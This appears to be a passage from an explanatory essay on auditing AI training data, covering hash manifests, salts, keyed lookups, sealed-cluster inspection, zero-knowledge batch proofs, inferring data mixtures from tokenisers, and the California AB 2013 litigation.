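Documents 0 to 5 appear once each, all in the first half. Documents 6 and 7 appear three times each, and documents 8 and 9 appear twice each, both times in the second half. An outsider can tell, without seeing the text, that the developer repeated some material and saved some for the end. An outsider who learns that document 8 is a mathematics textbook can infer that document 9 probably contains something similar. Renumbering the documents at random wouldn't help much, because an outsider could still group them by their pattern of use. The developer could give a document a new label each time it is used, but an auditor would then need a private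 list of labels to count how often a benchmark question appeared in training.

Lengths can also identify documents. A detailed log gives the positions of the first and last token of every piece, which reveals how long each document is. Millions of short web pages have the same length, but a book of 148,213 tokens may be the only document of that length, so anyone with the book and the tokeniser could recognise it in the log.

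### How plain hashes reveal the filter

A manifest of plain hashes looks unreadable, but anyone who holds a document can test whether it is there. A competitor could download a public web crawl, hash every saved page and look up each hash. Here are invented results for four websites:

| Website | Pages in the crawl | Pages in the manifest | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beekeeping association | 400 | 312 | 78% |
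| Student forum | 2,000 | 900 | 45% |
| Pesticide manufacturer | 250 | 10 | 4% |
| Online shop | 9,000 | 90 | 1% |

The competitor now has 1,312 pages that the developer kept and 10,338 that it rejected. A classifier trained on these examples would imitate the developer's filter without the competitor ever seeing its code. If the competitor also had the ordering log, it could see which pages the developer repeated and therefore probably rated highest.

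This takes little computation. Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion web documents, which would come to about 1,000 TB at 4 kilobytes each. If one processor core hashes 1 GB per second, 100 cores would hash them all in just under three hours, although downloading and unpacking the pages would take longer.

The match works only if the competitor hashes exactly the same bytes. If the manifest lists only hashes of filtered text, the competitor has to reproduce the developer's extraction and cleaning. A missing hash could then mean that the filter rejected the page or that the text differs by one space. But a developer who wants to help auditors will record a hash of the raw file, name the extraction software and use a standard canonical form, each of which also helps the competitor.

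### Secret salts

The developer can stop people from testing guesses by joining a secret random value, called a salt, to each document before hashing it. Under the earlier toy rule (3 × left + 7 × right, last two digits), a salt of 61 and a document hash of 52 give 183 + 364 = 547, so the manifest lists 47. A competitor who has the document computes 52 and doesn't find it in the manifest. Trying every possible salt doesn't help, because other documents can also give 47. For example, a document with the hash 53 gives 47 when the salt is 92, since 276 + 371 = 647.

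In the toy version, the developer could exploit this by claiming that 47 stands for the second document. With SHA-256 and a 32-byte salt, nobody knows a practical way to find a second pair with the same value. The entry therefore hides the document but commits the developer to it. To prove the manifest includes a document, the developer reveals that document's salt, and anyone can repeat the calculation.

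Every document needs its own salt. If they all shared one, the first proof would reveal it and expose the whole list. Storing 15 billion salts of 32 bytes would take 480 GB, but the developer can avoid storing them by calculating each salt from one secret key and the document's number.

Xu and colleagues add a random value when they commit to a model's weights, but not when they commit to its training documents. Their Merkle tree is meant to commit to a dataset without revealing the documents, but it has plain SHA-256 hashes at the bottom, and each inclusion proof includes the hash of a neighbouring document. In the tree with four documents, the proof for C included 90, the hash of D, so an auditor who had a copy of D would learn that the developer had it too. Salting the hashes at the bottom prevents this.

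A serious drawback of salts is that they block authors and exam owners as well as competitors, because all of them search the manifest the same way. To find out whether a model trained on her novel, an author hashes the text and looks for the hash. The owner of the beekeeping exam does the same, and so does a competitor with any text it holds. Any method that lets the public search the manifest without permission also lets a competitor search it with an entire web crawl.

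Salts also prevent proofs of absence. An auditor could confirm that the hash 40 was missing from a sorted list because she knew it belonged between 36 and 52. If the entries are salted, she can't calculate where an absent document would go. The developer can still prove to the exam's owner that a question is in the data, but has no simple way to prove that it isn't.

### Letting someone answer queries

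A keyed hash works like an ordinary hash but needs a secret key, so only the person or organisation holding the key can search the manifest for a document. An author sends her text to the keyholder, who computes the keyed hash and looks it up, which works because the same key and document always give the same value. The keyholder can check who is asking and limit the number of queries.

The author has to trust the answer, and a keyholder could compute the wrong value and report that it found nothing. A verifiable random function, a kind of keyed hash, solves this by producing a proof that the value is correct without revealing the key. If the developer sorts the list by these values, it can prove absence as well as presence. If an exam's owner doesn't want to show the questions to the keyholder, private set intersection can keep them hidden.

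Limiting the number of questions protects the list of documents much better than it protects the mixture. At 1,000 questions a day, a competitor would need about 657 years to test the 240 million DCLM-Baseline pages that Gensyn took for OPEN-1B. But a random sample of 1,000 pages is enough to estimate, to within about three percentage points, the share that the developer kept. In ten days, the competitor could do this for ten kinds of website. It would be better to answer questions about a web page only for people who can prove that they control the site, for example by placing a given code on it.

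The developer may prefer not to find a match, so a regulator could hold the key instead. Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023), in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, propose a more ambitious institution, a national data trust that would collect text from the web and license it to commercial developers for a share of their revenue. The trust would also check that participating developers used only its data. It would know which documents were available, but would still need each developer's manifest and log to tell an author whether a particular model had been trained on her work.

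### Publishing less, or publishing later

A developer can publish only the Merkle root of its manifest. The root reveals no documents, and nobody can use it to check whether a document is included without knowing the rest of the list. The developer can still prove to an author that her book is included, but nobody can search the records without the developer's help.

A developer might publish only coarse totals, such as that web pages made up 50% to 60% of the tokens and code 20% to 30%. Totals like these can help someone studying which languages or subjects the training data covers poorly, but they don't show an author or the owner of an exam whether their work was included. Publishing several sets of totals can also reveal more than the developer intended. If the developer publishes totals before and after adding a collection, readers can subtract one set from the other to estimate the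 collection's size.

Another option is to publish the full records after a delay of about two years, when the mixture has lost some of its commercial value. A dated root published at the start would show that the developer hadn't changed the records in the meantime. The delay doesn't protect people whose private information is in the data, and it would hold up most investigations when they are most useful. An inflated benchmark score matters most when the model is new, and a poisoned model could do harm for two years before an outsider could trace the cause.

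| Method | What it hides | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Secret salts | Whether the manifest lists a guessed document | Independent lookup, simple proofs of absence |
| Keyed hashes | The same, except from the keyholder | Lookup without the keyholder's permission |
| Merkle root only | All individual entries | Any search without the developer's help |
| Coarse totals | Individual documents and exact shares | Lookup, tracing and replay |
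| Delayed release | The newest mixture | Outside investigation while the model is new |

These methods work better together. The public could see the root and coarse totals, authors and exam owners could ask a keyholder about their own texts, and a few auditors could examine the full log under supervision. All three groups would need records tied to the same root. Otherwise the developer could show auditors one manifest and use another to answer authors' questions.

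### Inspecting the data in a sealed cluster

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how a government could check a training run without seeing the data. The developer first gives the inspector only hashes of the training transcript, which contains the settings, the ordered data and the checkpoints. Later, the developer loads the real transcript into a "trusted cluster", a group of computers that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. Programs on the cluster check that the files match the hashes, repeat parts of the training and test whether the run followed the agreed rules, and only the result leaves the cluster.

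One of Shavit's examples is a check on whether the training text contains code for exploiting security flaws. The same cluster could check a limit on how much data comes from a given source. Counting the log entries from each source takes little computation, so most of the computation would go into replaying training steps to confirm that the log is accurate.

An inspector who may ask anything could work out the mixture from the answers alone. The inspector could ask whether code makes up more than half of the data, then whether it makes up more than a quarter or three quarters, depending on the first answer, and so on. Seven yes-or-no questions would be enough to find code's share to the nearest percentage point. The two sides therefore have to agree on the questions beforehand.

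Shavit presents a design without measuring its cost, but acknowledges that clusters compatible with each developer's training system could be hard to maintain. To reduce the neutral cluster's workload, Shavit suggests that developers could repeat parts of the training in their own data centres and answer the inspector's questions about them. Shavit expects developers to accept an extra cost of 1% far more readily than one of 20%.

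Secure hardware could replace some of the sealed cluster. Some processors can run a program in a protected area called an enclave and sign a statement identifying the program. An auditor could then confirm that a total came from the approved counting program, even though the program ran on the developer's machine. Akgül and colleagues used an enclave to run the program that selects their training batches, which lengthened training by 3% to 6%.

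*ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) points out that enclaves are vulnerable to side-channel attacks, which recover secrets from clues such as how long a calculation takes. Enclaves also require everyone to trust a central party. Shavit adds that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its safeguards, and a developer has that access to its own chips. Shavit proposes inspecting a random sample of chips for damage afterwards.

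### Proving that the batches obeyed a limit

Akgül and colleagues use zero-knowledge proofs to show that a fine-tuning run stayed within limits on each kind of data. The rule is

Σ M eₜ ≤ γ

where eₜ marks the documents used at step t, M assigns each document to a category, and γ lists the most documents allowed from each category. The sum covers every step in an epoch.

For example, suppose documents A and B are web pages, C is a medical record and D is computer code. The limits are three uses of web pages, one of medical records and two of code files. If step 1 uses A and C and step 2 uses B and D, the totals are two for web pages, one for medical records and one for code, so the run passes. If step 2 used C again instead of D, the total for medical records would be two, and the developer couldn't produce a valid proof. The auditor learns that the totals are within the limits, but not the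 totals themselves or which documents the program used. The developer can also reveal the exact total for one category if the auditor asks.

The proofs cover only the weights that LoRA fine-tuning adds. The resource requirements below are for 2,048-token sequences and, unless otherwise noted in the table, the smaller of the two main sets of added weights.

| Task | Measured cost |
|---|---|
| Proving one training step | 16.8 seconds, or 31.2 with twice as many added weights |
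| Hiding which documents are in the batch | 6.4% more time per step |
| Combining 10,000 step proofs | 8.7 minutes on four graphics processors |
| Checking the final 4.1 MB proof | 0.18 seconds |

Proving 10,000 training steps one after another would take about 50 hours with hidden batches. Checking the proofs is fast enough for an auditor to do on a laptop. Akgül and colleagues also tried to work out from the proofs whether a given document was in a hidden batch, and did no better than chance.

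These figures need independent confirmation. The preprint doesn't name the trained model. Its limits add up to 15,600 items per epoch, but 10,000 steps of 64 items each would use 640,000, so the limits may have covered only part of the data. The proof also depends on the developer's document labels. If the developer labelled a medical record as general text, the totals would still pass.

Hiding the batches also prevents outsiders from replaying them. Akgül and colleagues suggest alternating between hidden periods and open ones, in which anyone with the data can recalculate the batches, but the open periods would reveal some of the mixture.

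Namazi and colleagues' system links a model's answers to a dataset that some authority has approved, such as a hospital's patient records, and they report making a proof in under a second. Instead of proving every step, the system offers a statistical guarantee that the model couldn't have reached its final state without exposure to that dataset. This guarantee wouldn't by itself rule out training on other data as well, and it doesn't show how much of the mixture came from each source.

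Random sampling would be a much simpler way to check a developer's totals. After the developer commits to its log, an auditor picks 1,000 packed sequences at random, and the developer reveals only those. If 42% of the tokens in them are code, the share for the whole run is probably within about three percentage points of that. The auditor can also read the sequences to judge whether the labels are right. In the 15-trillion-token run considered earlier, this would reveal fewer than one sequence in a million. Sampling wouldn't work for checking a strict limit on something rare, since 1,000 sequences could easily include none of it.

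### What tokenisers already reveal

Developers have good reason to keep the mixture secret, since a competitor could copy the results of their experiments without paying for them, and an attacker who knew the filter could write poisoned pages that pass it. A common reply is that the mixture leaks anyway, and the best evidence comes from tokenisers. Many developers publish the tokeniser even when they keep the model private, because customers need it to estimate what a request will cost.

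Hayase and colleagues studied tokenisers made with byte-pair encoding, the usual method. This method starts with single bytes, finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a sample of text, and merges it into a new token. It repeats this thousands of times and saves the merges in order. The order shows which pair was most common at each stage, and that depends on the mixture of text in the sample. In GPT-4o's tokeniser, for example, the 52nd merge joins a semicolon to a line break, a combination typical of computer code.

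Suppose a tokeniser's sample contains only English and code. In every 1,000 pairs of each, four pairs occur this often:

| Pair | In English | In code |
|---|---|---|
| Two spaces | 2 | 34 |
| "t" and "h" | 30 | 6 |
| "p" and "r" | 6 | 22 |
| "q" and "u" | 1 | 1 |

Let α be the share of code. If the first merge joins two spaces, that pair must have been at least as common as "th", so

2(1 − α) + 34α ≥ 30(1 − α) + 6α

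which means that α is at least 0.5. If the next merge is "th", it must have been at least as common as "pr". Assuming that the first merge didn't change these counts,

30(1 − α) + 6α ≥ 6(1 − α) + 22α

and α is at most 0.6. Two merges have narrowed the share of code to between 50% and 60%, and a real tokeniser has tens of thousands.

With many categories, each merge gives a set of similar inequalities. Hayase and colleagues don't have the developer's text, so they count pairs in their own samples of each category. Small differences between the samples and the original can make the inequalities contradict each other, so the program allows violations and finds the shares that minimise the total violation. Using every inequality at once would take far too much memory, so the program starts with a few and adds those that its current answer violates. Solving takes a few minutes for a test case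 and up to a day for a difficult commercial tokeniser.

To measure the accuracy, the team trained 100 tokenisers for each test on random mixtures whose proportions they knew. The table converts their average results into a typical error, in percentage points, for each category's share.

| Mixture | Random guess | Better of two simpler methods | Hayase and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 human languages | 20 | 9 | 0.02 |
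| 112 human languages | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.01 |
| 5 programming languages | 20 | 5 | 0.06 |
| 5 kinds of English source | 20 | 14 | 1.3 |

The last row matters most for a developer's recipe, because it separates web pages, books, Wikipedia, academic papers and code. Its error is larger, but 1.3 points is still close enough to be useful to a competitor. However, the test conditions were favourable, because the team drew its samples from the same collections it used to train the tokenisers, which an outsider can't do for a commercial model.

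Applied to commercial tokenisers, the method gave these estimates:

| Tokeniser | Estimated content of its training text |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 99% English |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% code |
| GPT-4o | 39% text in languages other than English |
| Mistral Nemo | 47% text in languages other than English |
| Claude | About 60% code |

Some of these estimates agree with what the developers had already disclosed, but nobody outside the companies can check the rest. The estimates describe the text used to make the tokeniser, which can differ from the text used to train the model. For example, the first 100,000 merges in Llama 3's tokeniser are copied from GPT-3.5's, so analysing them would reveal OpenAI's choices instead of Meta's. Hayase and colleagues used only the last 27,744 merges, and estimated that the text behind them was 48% non-English and 30% code.

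A tokeniser therefore reveals roughly what a statement of coarse totals would, which weakens the case for keeping such totals secret, at least for languages and code. The case for protecting the full log is no weaker, because the tokeniser's merges don't reveal which pages passed the filter, or how often and when they appeared in training. A developer can keep the tokeniser from revealing the model's data mixture by training it on a different one.

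### Secrecy and access in court

California's law AB 2013 requires developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data. Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued to block it on 29 December 2025, three days before the first deadline. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that the company argues the law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak, destroys its property by making it disclose trade secrets, and is too vague.

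The district court refused to suspend the law while the case continued. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, 2026, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*). California replied that the law serves an important public interest in transparency (Weld, 2026, *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*). At the hearing on 18 November 2026, the judges seemed sceptical of xAI's position and mentioned recent rulings that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change (Atkins, 2026, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*). The court had published no decision by 28 November (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

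Much depends on how strictly the judges test the law. The lower court asked whether California had a valid interest in the information. xAI wants a much stricter test, and California wants a more lenient one. Transformer reports that a broad ruling for xAI on free speech could threaten nearly any disclosure law, while a ruling on trade secrets or vagueness would probably have narrower effects.

AB 2013 requires developers to disclose far less than a manifest would. Popular AI notes that an illustrator might learn from a summary which dataset to check and when the developer collected it, but the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works. xAI is therefore resisting a disclosure about as detailed as coarse totals. A law that required developers to publish plain hashes of every document would probably face stronger trade-secret objections.

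A lawsuit can also give a few people access to data that the public can't see. In the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI, the company let the plaintiffs' experts search its training data on virtual machines it provided. In November 2024, the plaintiffs told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased the search results on one machine, and that the recovered files had lost their names and folder structure. They didn't accuse OpenAI of doing this deliberately, and OpenAI blamed a settings change the plaintiffs had requested. Inspectors who work on a developer's machines should therefore keep a copy of their results where the developer can't alter it. They also need a manifest that the developer committed to before the dispute, to check whether they are searching the files the model trained on.
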